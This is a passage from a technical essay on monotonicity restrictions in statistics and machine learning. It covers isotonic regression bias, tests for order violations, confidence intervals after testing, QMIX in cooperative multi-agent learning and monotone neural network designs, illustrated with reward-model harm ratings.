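With 1,000 ratings per grade, each fitted value has a standard error of about 0.007, but the values at the two ends are wrong by 0.2, or 28 standard errors. An analyst who checked the fit by resampling the ratings would see almost no variation and might conclude that the fit was accurate.

When the truth runs wholly against the assumed order, the fit is steadier than it would be if the truth were flat and the restriction correct. Fang and Guntuboyina computed the expected squared distance from the fit to θ̃, summed over all points and divided by σ², as the noise becomes small. The limit is 1 for a fully reversed truth and 2.28 for a flat truth with five grades. The flat truth has the higher limit because noise determines where the blocks begin and end. When the truth is reversed and the noise is small, the data nearly always run the wrong way too, so the fit averages all of them.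 In an intermediate case from their paper, six values form three wrong-way pairs and the projection is also constant. The limit there is 1.83, compared with 2.45 for six equal values.

A small standard error is therefore no evidence that the restriction is true. The distance between the raw means and the fit is more informative, and tests of the restriction use it.

### When the truth violates the restriction in one place

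Now suppose the true means are 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, so that only grades 1 and 2 are in the wrong order. With enough ratings, the fit pools those two at 0.6 and leaves the other three unchanged. Both pooled values are off by 0.1, so the average squared bias across the five grades is 0.004, a fifth of that in the fully reversed case. If these are reward-model scores, raters would prefer the grade 2 answer to the grade 1 answer in 55% of comparisons, but the fit predicts 50%.

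When the true means violate the restriction, the fit can also reverse and enlarge a difference between grades that are not neighbours. For example, if three grades have true mean rewards of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the non-increasing fit pools the first two at 0.5 and leaves the third at 0.2. The first grade's true mean reward is 0.1 lower than the third's, but its fitted reward is 0.3 higher.

A monotone fit can be less accurate than the raw data if the truth changes direction even once by a large enough amount. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019) considers sequences that are monotone within each of several pieces but not overall. It shows that isotonic regression over the whole range has a strictly larger risk than the raw data when the true sequence is far enough from every monotone sequence. Even with only two pieces, there is no upper limit on this distance or on the risk. Making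 every rise and fall ten times larger multiplies the squared bias by a hundred but does not change the noise in the raw data.

### How far can a single fitted value move?

An average bias can hide a large error at one grade, but the min-max formula gives a limit for each grade separately. Let ε be the largest wrong-way gap in the true means, which under a non-increasing restriction is the largest value of θⱼ − θᵢ for any grade i below grade j. If there is no such rise, ε is zero. Applied to the true means, the formula is

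θ̃ⱼ = max over v ≥ j of ( min over u ≤ j of the average of θᵤ, …, θᵥ ).

For the upper limit, taking u = j inside the brackets shows that the minimum is at most the average of θⱼ, …, θᵥ. No later value exceeds θⱼ by more than ε, so this average is at most θⱼ + ε for every v, and hence θ̃ⱼ ≤ θⱼ + ε.

Setting v = j gives the lower limit, because the maximum is at least the smallest average of a run that ends at grade j. Every earlier value is at least θⱼ − ε, since otherwise the gap between it and θⱼ would exceed ε. Hence θ̃ⱼ ≥ θⱼ − ε, and the projection moves no value by more than ε.

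Yang and Barber (2018), in *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*, prove the same limit and a partial converse, that if no value moves by more than d, the largest wrong-way gap is at most 2d. The largest movement is therefore always between ε/2 and ε. Both five-grade examples are at the lower end, since the largest movement is 0.2 for the fully reversed means, which have a gap of 0.4, and 0.1 for the means with one violation, which have a gap of 0.2. The movement comes close to ε when one low value precedes many high ones. If harmless answers have a true mean of 0.2 and nine grades of harm each have a true mean of 0.6, the pooled value is 0.56, and the reward for harmless answers is wrong by 0.36 out of a possible 0.4.

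This limit helps someone who is unsure of a direction but confident that any exception is small. If the true reward never rises by more than 0.05 as harm increases, the restriction cannot bias any fitted value by more than 0.05. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of a grade's raw mean is above 0.05 until the grade has 100 ratings.

Yang and Barber also give confidence bands that hold at every point simultaneously. The band for θ̃ narrows as longer runs of neighbouring points can be averaged. To cover the true values as well, it must be wider by ε on each side. With 100,000 ratings, σ = 1 and 95% confidence, the margin for noise is about 0.07 on a level stretch of 10,000 points. A wrong-way gap of 0.1 would widen the band by more than the noise does, and more data would not reduce that widening. The analyst has to supply ε, so the band for the true values is only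 as reliable as that judgement.

### Why might data contradict a direction?

Suppose the ratings show reward rising from one grade of harm to a worse one, by much more than noise could explain. The assumed direction may be false, for example because some harms are justified. Or the direction may be correct but the data confounded, meaning that something else differs between the grades. Or the labels may be biased, as when raters overlook a kind of harm or past hiring decisions reflect prejudice. Isotonic regression produces the same fit in all three cases, but the restriction is wrong only if the direction is false.

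*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known case of confounding. A model trained on hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. But a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk before treatment. Using the model for that decision could have meant sending patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

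Requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk would remove the dangerous negative effect from the model but would not recover the true effect. In an invented example, one patient in ten has asthma, and 20% of asthmatic patients and 12% of the others would die without intensive care, but the recorded death rates are 6% and 12%. The restricted model would predict 11.4% for both groups. For asthmatic patients, this is closer to 20% than the recorded 6% is, but it still implies that asthma adds no risk. Further records from the same hospitals would contain the same treatment effect, so the unrestricted model would predict them more accurately, and they would not show that the restricted model is better for deciding on admission.

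The same thing can happen with ratings. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, harm lowers the reward by 0.2 in a model that includes usefulness. If usefulness is left out, the estimated reward rises with harm, and the harm rule turns that rise into a tie.

Yang and Barber's main theorem bounds the error that biased labels can cause. Isotonic regression never increases the distance between two sequences, provided the measure of distance does not grow when two neighbouring values are replaced by their average. The largest difference at any single grade is one such measure. So if the true means obey the rule and the labels are biased by at most 0.1 at every grade, the fit is within 0.1 of the truth at every grade.

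The restriction corrects only the part of a bias that disturbs the order. Suppose the true means for grades 0 to 4 are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and raters overrate grade 3 by 0.3. Its biased mean of 0.6 is above grade 2's mean of 0.5, so the fit pools the two grades at 0.55. This reduces the error at grade 3 from 0.3 to 0.25, but grade 2 gains an error of 0.05. If raters instead overrated the more harmful grades progressively, giving means of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the order would be intact, so the restriction would leave the error of 0.4 at the most harmful grade unchanged, along with the smaller errors at the other grades.

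In both situations, confounded data and biased labels, the quantity we want to estimate obeys the restriction, so projection cannot increase the total squared error. This holds whether the data differ from the truth because of noise, intensive care or careless raters. If the direction is false, projection moves accurate averages away from the truth. Imposing a direction against clear evidence in the data therefore requires a reason from outside the data, such as knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

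The data may also contradict a correct direction because the points are in the wrong order. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a two-class task. They sort the items by a rough probability for each one and run isotonic regression on the items' actual labels. If the rough probabilities put the items in the right order, the bound on the estimate's error shrinks to zero as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of items. If random noise disturbs the rough probabilities, the bound keeps a term proportional to the noise's standard deviation. Adding items does not reduce that term, although the actual error may be smaller than the bound. When each rough probability is the share of yes votes among 50 raters, the noise's standard deviation is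 at most about 0.07, and only more votes per item will lower it.

### A wrong restriction that changes a decision

When a learned system uses its estimates to choose actions, a false restriction can lead to bad choices as well as inaccurate estimates. One example comes from cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to earn a shared reward. The agents train together but must later act separately, so each needs its own score for each of its actions. QMIX, a method from 2018, combines these scores into an estimate of the joint value through a function that never decreases when an agent's score increases. QMIX uses this restriction for convenience, because it ensures that when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, the combination also has the highest estimated joint value.

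Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, tested QMIX on a game with two agents, three actions each and a single move. The shared payoffs are:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best outcome is for both agents to choose A. But A is agent 1's best action only if agent 2 also chooses A, and otherwise it is the worst. A monotone combination must rank agent 1's actions the same way whatever agent 2 does, so it cannot match these payoffs.

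After 20,000 training steps with the agents acting at random, QMIX estimated a value of about −8.08 for all five combinations that include A, and values near zero for the rest. The average payoff of those five combinations is −8, so QMIX had in effect pooled the 8 with the four −12s. The agents' highest-scoring actions were B and C, which earn 0 instead of 8. VDN, an older method that adds the agents' scores, also ended up with a pair of actions that earns 0.

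The restriction does not fully explain this failure, because training did not find a better monotone function that was available. That function assigns 8 when both agents choose A and −6 to every other combination, so both agents would correctly choose A. Its squared error over the nine combinations is 288, compared with 320 for the pooled solution that QMIX nearly reached.

Son and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger task, where predators on a grid get a reward of 1 for catching prey together and a penalty when one catches it alone. A higher penalty makes the task less monotone, because approaching the prey is good only if another predator does so too. With a penalty of 0.5, predators trained with QMIX or VDN learned to catch the prey, though more slowly than with QTRAN, the paper's new method. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, those trained with QMIX or VDN learned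 to run away from the prey.

QTRAN learns the joint value without a monotone restriction and requires only that the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action. It found the payoff of 8 in the matrix game. But dropping the restriction made training harder. With four predators and the highest penalty, basic QTRAN never reached a positive reward, and only a variant with a stricter training condition kept improving.

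*Weighted QMIX* (2020), by Rashid and colleagues, keeps the monotone combination but gives less weight in the least-squares fit to errors on poor joint actions. In the matrix game, this can help by widening the gap in error between the function that ranks A highest and those that rank it lowest. If every combination except A with A has a weight of one tenth, the squared errors are about 29 and at least 116, compared with 288 and 320 without the weights. *QPLEX* (2020), by Wang and colleagues, uses a network that can represent any joint value for which the agents' separate best actions form the best joint action, so it can match this game's payoffs exactly.

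## Can data show whether the restriction holds?

Collecting more ratings cannot remove the bias that a false restriction causes, but it does make the violation easier to detect. Statisticians can test for violations using the distance between the raw means and the monotone fit. An older test uses the same fit but assumes the restriction holds, and people often confuse the two tests.

### The trend test and the violation test

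A significance test rejects a null hypothesis when the data would be improbable under it. The trend test's null hypothesis is that all grades of harm have the same mean reward, and its alternative is that the means fall somewhere and never rise. It therefore assumes the order and tests for an effect. The violation test's null hypothesis is the order itself, and its alternative is any departure from that order.

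Let y be the raw means, each with known variance σ², let ȳ be their overall average, and let θ̂ be the non-increasing fit. For normal data with equally sized groups, the likelihood ratio statistics are

T = ‖θ̂ − ȳ‖² / σ² for the trend test, and

W = ‖y − θ̂‖² / σ² for the violation test.

The residuals y − θ̂ are orthogonal to the fit and to any constant sequence, so T and W add up to ‖y − ȳ‖²/σ², the usual statistic for testing whether the means differ at all.

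In the first five-grade example, the raw means were 0.90, 0.60, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10. If each grade has m ratings, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, then T is 1.61m and W is 0.02m. At the 5% level, the trend is significant if T exceeds 5.05, which would take four ratings per grade. The rise between grades 1 and 2 is significant only if W exceeds 7.66, which would take 384 ratings per grade.

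### The chi-bar-squared distribution

These thresholds come from a mixture of chi-squared distributions. A chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, χ²_d, is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. Three equally sized groups are enough to derive the mixture.

Suppose the three true means are equal. Subtracting the overall average from the raw means leaves a point in a plane, and the noise is equally likely to push it in any direction. The six possible orderings of the means divide the plane into six 60-degree wedges. One wedge contains the sequences that obey the restriction, and the fit is the nearest point in that wedge.

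- In 60 of the 360 degrees, the raw means already obey the order. The fit equals the data, so W is zero and T is χ²₂.
- In 180 degrees, the nearest point is on an edge of the wedge, where two of the means are equal. T measures the squared distance along the edge and W the squared distance to it. Each is χ²₁.
- In the other 120 degrees, the nearest point is the tip of the wedge, where all three means are equal. T is zero and W is χ²₂.

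For c above zero, this gives

P(T > c) = ½ P(χ²₁ > c) + ⅙ P(χ²₂ > c),

P(W > c) = ½ P(χ²₁ > c) + ⅓ P(χ²₂ > c).

The weights for T are therefore 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 on zero, one and two degrees of freedom, and W has the same weights in reverse. At c = 3.82, the first formula gives 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05. At c = 4.58, the second gives 0.016 + 0.034 = 0.05. The ordinary test has a threshold of 5.99 because it always has two degrees of freedom. The weights for T are also the probabilities that the fit has one, two or three distinct values, so the average number of distinct values is 1/3 + 2/2 + 3/6 = 1.83, which is the statistical dimension for three grades.

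The weights depend on the restriction and on the group sizes. If the middle group has ten times as many ratings as each of the others, the chance that the data fall in the right order when the true means are equal rises from 17% to 24%. For sign constraints on uncorrelated parameters, the weights are binomial, as *Asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic with inequality-constrained nuisance parameters* (2026) recounts, so two constraints have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. *Inference Under Convex Cone Alternatives for Correlated Data* derives the same kind of mixture for correlated observations, which would include several ratings by one person. Colombi and Forcina (2014), in *Testing order restrictions in contingency tables*, consider exact weights very hard to compute beyond about 15 inequalities. Simulation then works better. It draws random points, projects them onto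 the permitted region and counts how often each dimension occurs.

### A significant trend does not support the order

Suppose three grades, ordered from least to most harmful, have raw means of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, each with 20 ratings and a standard deviation of 0.5. The non-increasing fit is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. T is 4.8, above the threshold of 3.82, so the trend test rejects equality in favour of a reward that falls with harm, even though the least harmful grade has the lowest mean. W is 25.6, far above its threshold of 4.58, so it rejects the non-increasing restriction.

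Colombi and Forcina call this problem well known and note that some statisticians avoid such tests because of it. Analysts usually run the trend test first, then run the violation test if the trend test rejects equality. According to Colombi and Forcina, the published versions of this procedure do not control the combined error rate of the two steps. Colombi and Forcina use the joint distribution of T and W to choose between three conclusions: equal means, an ordered trend, or a violated order. With three groups and a 5% chance of each false rejection when the means are equal, the thresholds are 3.79 for T and 4.58 for W. The analyst concludes that the trend is ordered only if T is above its threshold and W is not. In the example, the analyst would conclude that the order is violated.

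Another version of the test makes it harder to conclude that the order holds when it doesn't, but it accepts equality more often when the order is violated.

### Why the violation test has little power

Many different sequences obey the order, and the violation test has to limit false rejections for all of them. Equality is the least favourable case, meaning the one with the most false rejections. To see why, write the data as y = θ* + e, where θ* obeys the order and e is noise. Let Π(e) be the projection of the noise alone. The sum of two non-increasing sequences is non-increasing, so θ* + Π(e) is a permitted sequence, and the closest permitted sequence is at least as close to y. Hence

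‖y − θ̂‖ ≤ ‖y − θ* − Π(e)‖ = ‖e − Π(e)‖.

The right-hand side is the distance that the same noise would produce if all the true means were equal. A threshold high enough for equal means is therefore high enough for every ordered sequence. This argument works only when the restriction defines a cone and the model is linear. Colombi and Forcina cite a 1991 result by Wolak that equality need not be the least favourable case in nonlinear problems.

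This protection reduces the test's power, the probability of detecting a real violation. Suppose one of three grades clearly deserves a higher reward than the other two, which are equal. Only one comparison is then in doubt, and a threshold of 2.71 would give a 5% error rate. The actual threshold of 4.58 gives 1.6%. If the reward instead rises between the two close grades by two standard errors of their difference, the test detects the rise 44% of the time, compared with 64% at the lower threshold. With five grades and only one pair in doubt, the threshold is 7.66 and the detection rate falls to 22%. In that case, an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.10 requires about 650 ratings per grade, compared with about 310 for an analyst who knew in advance which pair to test.

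### Testing a whole curve

When harm is a continuous score, an analyst also has to decide how wide a stretch of the curve to examine at once. Bowman, Jones and Gijbels (1996), in *Testing Monotonicity of Regression*, estimate the curve by local averaging and widen the averaging window, or bandwidth, until the estimate becomes monotone. The width required is their test statistic, and a very wide window means the data contain a substantial violation. To judge what counts as wide, they use a bootstrap in which they add resampled residuals to the monotone estimate, repeat the procedure on the new data, and see how often it needs a window at least as wide.

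This test fails when the true curve has a flat stretch. Small random wiggles there go both up and down, and only a very wide window removes them. That much smoothing gives the estimate a slope where the true curve is flat, so the bootstrap data need less smoothing than the original data and the violation looks significant. Kostyshak (2025), in *Flatness-Robust Critical Bandwidth*, simulated a monotone curve with a flat stretch. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejected monotonicity in 50% of samples of 100 observations and in nearly all samples of 10,000. Kostyshak's repair first computes a confidence band for the slope and drops every point where the band includes zero. Flat stretches cannot violate the restriction, so dropping them hides no violations. With the repair, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. The repair matters for the harm rule because a reward may well be flat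 up to some threshold of harm.

Hall and Heckman (2000), in *Testing for monotonicity of a regression mean by calibrating for linear functions*, avoid the problem by instead fitting a straight line to each run of neighbouring observations. They then compare the slope that goes furthest in the wrong direction with what noise produces around a flat curve.

Ghosal, Sen and van der Vaart (2000), in *Testing Monotonicity of Regression*, test monotonicity using only the order of the observations. Near each point, they compare the pairs of observations that go the wrong way with those that go the right way, then take the largest standardised excess of wrong-way pairs across the whole range. Any increasing transformation of the responses leaves the result unchanged, so the test suits ratings on a scale whose steps may be unequal. They derive the threshold from theory, so the test needs no bootstrap.

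Because a rank-based test ignores the size of the differences between ratings, it can miss a violation. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (Chetverikov, 2012) shows this with a counterexample, which can be reversed to fit the harm rule. Suppose the mean rating equals the harm score h, which violates the rule everywhere, and the noise is +2h or −2h with equal probability. Every rating is then 3h or −h. If the mean were flat at zero, the same noise would give ratings of 2h or −2h, and every pair of ratings would be in the same order as before. The test therefore rejects no more often than it would for a flat curve, however many ratings there are.

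Chetverikov's own test keeps the sizes. For a window s, it computes

B(s) = sum of Qₛ(i, j) × (Yᵢ − Yⱼ),

over all pairs in which answer i is more harmful than answer j. Y is the rating, and the weight Qₛ is positive only if both answers are inside the window. Under the harm rule, B(s) is zero or negative on average. The test divides each B(s) by its standard error and takes the largest value over many locations and window widths. Narrow windows can find short violations, and wide ones can find slight violations that go on for longer. With 1,000 ratings, the recommended settings give four widths at each of 1,000 locations. Trying so many windows raises the threshold, but only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

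The threshold can again be set by assuming a flat curve, but the test then loses power, as it does for separate grades. Chetverikov therefore drops the windows in which the curve clearly moves in the permitted direction and simulates the threshold from the rest, a step that can be repeated until no more windows drop out. In large samples, the error rate stays at the chosen level. Chetverikov also extends the test to several inputs, which a ceteris paribus restriction requires, and describes this case as harder.

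More recent methods test the restriction at particular points. Sen (2025), in *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests for Shape Constraints*, tests slopes at points chosen in advance and allows successive observations to be dependent. With this test, several apparent departures from theory in equity markets were not statistically significant. Zhao and Kaplan (2025), in *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity*, test each step of a grid separately while limiting the chance of any false rejection. Separate tests can identify a short segment where the function goes the wrong way, whereas a single test of the whole curve would reject the function without identifying the segment.

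### Objections to the likelihood ratio tests

In the 1980s and 1990s, several statisticians argued that likelihood ratio tests are inferior for hypotheses about order. Perlman and Wu (1999) defended the tests in *The Emperor's New Tests*. One disputed case is a test that can confirm a direction. Its null hypothesis is that at least one of two true means is zero or negative, and its alternative is that both are positive. If the two sample means are independent with variance 1, the 5% likelihood ratio test rejects the null hypothesis only when both sample means exceed 1.645.

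If both true means are exactly zero, this happens with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. With p means, the probability is 0.05 to the power p. The test is therefore biased in the technical sense that, for some true alternatives, it rejects the null hypothesis less than 5% of the time. Roger Berger and others constructed tests with the same maximum error rate and more power for every alternative, and concluded that the likelihood ratio test was deficient.

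Perlman and Wu reply that the new tests gain power by rejecting the null hypothesis on data that are not evidence against it. One of Berger's tests can lead to the conclusion that all the true means are positive when all the sample means are negative. The new tests also falsely reject more often everywhere within the null hypothesis, although their maximum false rejection rate is still 5%. In another example, the more powerful test favours the alternative for some data that are closer to the null hypothesis. They argue that a test should reject the null hypothesis only if the alternative fits the data significantly better, and they would give up unbiasedness where it conflicts with this. They concede that likelihood ratio tests can fail badly in other problems, and that a strong prior belief could justify some of the odd-looking rejections.

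Their reply is convincing against these particular replacements, but it does not remove the difficulty with the trend test. By their criterion, rejecting equality for the means 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 is correct, because a declining sequence fits those means better than a constant does. But the means are neither constant nor declining, and the trend test compares only those two descriptions. Perlman and Wu also mention a separate criticism by Cohen and Sackrowitz, about anomalous behaviour of likelihood ratio tests with ordered alternatives, and answer it in another paper.

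### Why passing the test does not confirm the restriction

Suppose the reward truly rises by 0.10 between two of five grades, the other grades are well separated, and each grade has 50 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5. The violation test detects the rise only about 4% of the time, so a nonsignificant result is expected whether the rule is true or false.

*Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013) includes simulations with a curve that falls by 1 over its range but has a small bump in the middle, where it rises by about 0.04 over an eighth of the range. The paper describes such a violation as difficult to detect in small data sets, though its method classifies the curves correctly as the sample grows.

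If there is no limit on how steep a curve can be, no sample is large enough to rule out a violation of the harm rule. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1, and we add a spike over an interval of width w to a curve that obeys the rule. If n harm scores are spread evenly at random, the chance that any of them falls inside the interval is at most nw. If none does, the data are the same as the curve without the spike would have produced. A test that wrongly rejects the rule at most 5% of the time will therefore detect the spike with probability at most 0.05 + nw. With 1,000 harm scores and a width of 0.00001, that limit is 6%, however high the spike.

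The argument also applies in reverse, to a test meant to confirm the rule with at most a 5% chance of confirming it when it is false. A curve with a very narrow spike breaks the rule, so the test confirms the rule for that curve at most 5% of the time. Without the spike, the curve follows the rule but produces nearly the same data, so the test confirms a true rule no more than 5% of the time either, which is no better than a random draw that ignores the data.

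Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry for features such as the number of peaks in a probability distribution. Data can show with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but they generally cannot set an upper limit, because another peak may be too small to detect. Donoho's method finds the smallest number of peaks among all the distributions compatible with the data. For the harm rule, the corresponding statement would be that the reward somewhere rises with harm by at least a certain amount. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* concludes that a useful confidence band therefore requires an assumption about smoothness or shape. A band that assumes a curve is monotone cannot be used as evidence that the curve is monotone.

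### What data can confirm

On a fixed grid, data can provide stronger support for the restriction. Zhao and Kaplan reverse the null hypotheses, so to support the harm rule, one would test at each step the hypothesis that the reward does not fall. Rejecting it is strong evidence that the reward falls there. The steps where it is rejected form an inner confidence set, which in large samples has at least a 95% chance of containing only steps where the reward falls. The outer set contains every step where the hypothesis that the reward falls is not rejected.

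With 50 ratings per grade in the first five-grade example, the four changes in mean reward are −3, +1, −4 and −2 standard errors. Holm's step-down correction, a standard way to allow for several tests, puts three of the four steps in the inner set. The outer set contains all four, because the rise of one standard error between grades 1 and 2 is not significant. A cautious designer could impose the rule only on the inner set.

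The harm rule allows ties, but this method cannot confirm one. If two grades deserve the same reward, no amount of data will reliably show that the reward falls from the less harmful grade to the more harmful one. But data can show that any rise is smaller than a tolerance ε fixed in advance. For every pair of grades, the test takes the amount by which the mean of the more harmful grade exceeds that of the less harmful one and adds 1.645 standard errors. If all the results are below ε, we conclude that no true rise is as large as ε. The chance of wrongly drawing this conclusion is at most 5%, with no correction for the number of pairs, because any pair with a true rise of ε or more would have to pass its own 5% test. The likelihood ratio test that Perlman and Wu defend uses the same reasoning.

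Suppose ε is 0.05, grades 1 and 2 truly deserve the same reward, and the other grades are well separated. The procedure then confirms the tolerance 72% of the time with 1,000 ratings per grade and 94% of the time with 2,000. Yang and Barber's result implies that the confirmed tolerance also limits the bias that imposing the order can cause at any grade.

A conclusion about a grid of points extends to the whole curve only if the slope is limited. If the reward cannot change by more than L per unit of harm and the grid points are Δ apart, a tolerance of ε on the grid becomes ε + LΔ everywhere. With 21 points between 0 and 1 and L = 1, this adds 0.05. L has to come from outside knowledge, because the data could miss a narrow spike with a slope above L. Someone checking a trained model can query it at any input without rating noise, but they still need a slope limit to cover the gaps between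 the inputs they choose.

### Confidence intervals after a test

Analysts often test the restriction first, impose it if the test does not reject it, and then report confidence intervals as if they had planned to impose it from the start. These intervals can contain the true value far less often than their stated confidence level, even when there are only two grades.

Suppose the reward truly rises with harm, which violates the rule. The analyst runs a one-sided 5% test for a rise. If the rise is significant, the analyst reports the raw means with ordinary 95% intervals. Otherwise, the analyst imposes the rule and pools any means that are in the wrong order. The pooled mean has twice as many ratings, so its interval is narrower by a factor of √2. The table gives the probability that the interval for the less harmful grade contains that grade's true mean.

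| True rise, in standard errors of the difference | Chance that the rule passes the test | Coverage over all data sets | Coverage when the rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| 1 | 74% | 86% | 84% |
| 2 | 36% | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 9% | 89% | 15% |

When the true rise is two standard errors, the rule passes the test in about a third of data sets, and half of the intervals reported in those cases are wrong because the narrow interval allows for noise in the pooled mean but not for the bias from pooling two unequal grades. With enough ratings, the test will detect any fixed rise nearly every time. But at every sample size, some possible rise equals two standard errors, so the worst-case coverage does not improve.

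Using half the ratings for the test and the other half for the intervals does not solve the problem. The noise in the two halves is independent, but the pooled mean is still biased if the rule is false. If the intervals for the raw means are reported whatever the test's outcome, overall coverage stays at 95%, but the gain in precision from the restriction is lost. One can also widen the interval for the monotone fit by an upper confidence limit on the largest wrong-way gap. If the limit and the original interval each have 97.5% confidence, the combined statement has at least 95%.

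For a continuous harm score, the usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors can mislead even without a preliminary test, because the data determine which ratings the fit averages together. Guntuboyina and Sen survey intervals designed for monotone fits, but these assume the restriction holds.

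## How is a restriction built into a learned model, and what has it done in practice?

Isotonic regression orders the fitted values at the points in the data. A neural network or a set of decision trees also scores inputs that nobody has rated, and the rule should hold for those inputs too. Engineers can choose a model that cannot break the rule, penalise violations during training, or correct the model's outputs afterwards. Most of this literature is about functions that never decrease, and the harm rule fits that form if the model receives −h instead of h.

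### Models that cannot break the rule

The oldest construction makes every weight in a neural network non-negative. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a fixed function, the activation. If no weight is negative and the activation never decreases, raising an input can never lower the network's output. To restrict only some inputs, the designer allows the others to have first-layer weights of either sign. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises this recipe, which adds no trainable parameters.

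The construction works badly with the most common activation, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the input rises. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that a network combining such functions with non-negative weights is also convex. Each additional unit of harm could then lower the reward by no more than the previous unit did, so the network could not represent a reward that stays level up to a threshold and then drops. Designers therefore turned to activations such as the sigmoid, which level off at both ends. But these activations give training almost no gradient to follow where they are level, and they keep the network's output between fixed limits.

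Sartor and colleagues proved that ReLU is enough if the layers alternate between max(0, x) and its mirror image min(0, x). Two such layers can make a step:

max(0, min(0, αx − 0.5) + 1).

With α = 100, this is 0 for x below −0.005 and 1 for x above 0.005. Four layers of this kind can fit any finite set of points that respects the order. For each point, the first three layers mark out a region where the function should be at least as high as it is at that point. The last layer adds up the increases from one point to the next, none of which is negative. The design they recommend for training doesn't constrain the weights at all. It splits a layer's weights into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻ and computes

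W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where σ is the activation. Neither term can fall as x rises, because the negative weights multiply a function that never increases.

Min-max networks take maxima and minima of linear functions with non-negative slopes, so the output never falls when an input rises. Non-positive slopes give the opposite direction. For example, the reward min(0, 2 − h) is zero up to a harm h of 2 and then falls by 1 per unit of harm. A lattice stores a value at each point of a grid and interpolates between them, so the designer only has to keep neighbouring grid values in order. But the grid grows quickly with the number of inputs, and even with two points per input, ten inputs need 1,024 values.

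Decision-tree software applies the restriction while building each tree. When it evaluates a split on harm, it discards the split if the more harmful side would get a higher value. It also limits the values further down the tree, because a later split on one side could otherwise undo the order. The sum of many such trees still respects the direction. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes how three widely used libraries do this. XGBoost and LightGBM restrict splits and bound the values, and CatBoost also adjusts the values after each round of training.

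Another approach is to model the slope instead of the function. If g is any positive function, then

r(x, h) = r(x, 0) − ∫₀ʰ g(x, t) dt

always falls with h, and training can shape g freely. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use a discrete version. Their networks consist of adjustable curves, each controlled by a list of coefficients, and each coefficient equals the previous one plus exp(ω), where ω can be any number. The exponential is always positive, so no setting of the parameters breaks the rule. It also rules out exact ties, which the harm rule allows, although ω = −10 gives an increase of only 0.00005.

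All of these constructions guarantee the order at every input, including inputs unlike the training data. For networks that output a set of features for later use, Krasnov and colleagues prove that a monotone network needs at most twice as many features as an unrestricted one to keep the same groups of data points together. For example, x − x² rises and then falls between 0 and 1, but it is the difference between two rising functions, x and x², and a monotone network can output both. The theorem does not extend to a single final score such as a reward, because subtracting one feature from the other would bring back the fall that the restriction was meant to prevent.

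### Penalties during training

A penalty leaves the architecture alone. Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, draw a random input x and move one of its restricted features in the direction that should raise the output, which gives x′. They then add to the training loss

λ × the average of max(0, f(x) − f(x′))².

The penalty term is zero when the output moves in the right direction, and λ sets how heavily violations count. It follows from a prior belief that a function becomes exponentially less plausible as its average violation grows.

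The method was tested on data from 666 credit card applicants, to predict default, and from 345 patients, to predict daily drinks from five blood tests. The results are averages over 200 random splits into training and test data.

| Method | Credit: test error | Blood tests: test squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 23.7% | 0.873 |
| Neural network | 24.6% | 0.920 |
| Neural network, stopped early | 23.4% | 0.871 |
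| Neural network with the penalty | 21.8% | 0.830 |

Both improvements are statistically significant. However, the meanings of the credit features were confidential, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa could not use human knowledge to choose the directions. They assumed that each feature had some fixed direction and inferred it from a linear model fitted to the training data. The experiment therefore shows that monotonicity can prevent overfitting in small, noisy data sets, but it is weaker evidence about directions that people state in advance.

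In the credit task, the average violation on new test pairs fell from 0.0051 to 0.00002. In *Monotonic Networks* (1997), Sill writes that the penalty enforces monotonicity only approximately. Sartor and colleagues add that designers usually apply such penalties at the training examples, so the model may break the rule on unfamiliar inputs.

### Correcting the outputs afterwards

A designer can also leave training unchanged and correct the trained model's outputs. For a given answer, the designer evaluates the model at every grade of harm while holding the other features fixed, then uses the pooling algorithm to project the outputs onto the nearest ordered sequence. Wang and Gupta note that the projection separates into one small problem for each combination of the other features, so the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of values.

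Sorting is even simpler. In the first five-grade example, the values 0.60 and 0.70 at grades 1 and 2 would change places instead of merging at 0.65. If the true values are θ₁ ≥ θ₂ and the model has a < b in the wrong order, swapping them reduces the total squared error by

2(b − a)(θ₁ − θ₂),

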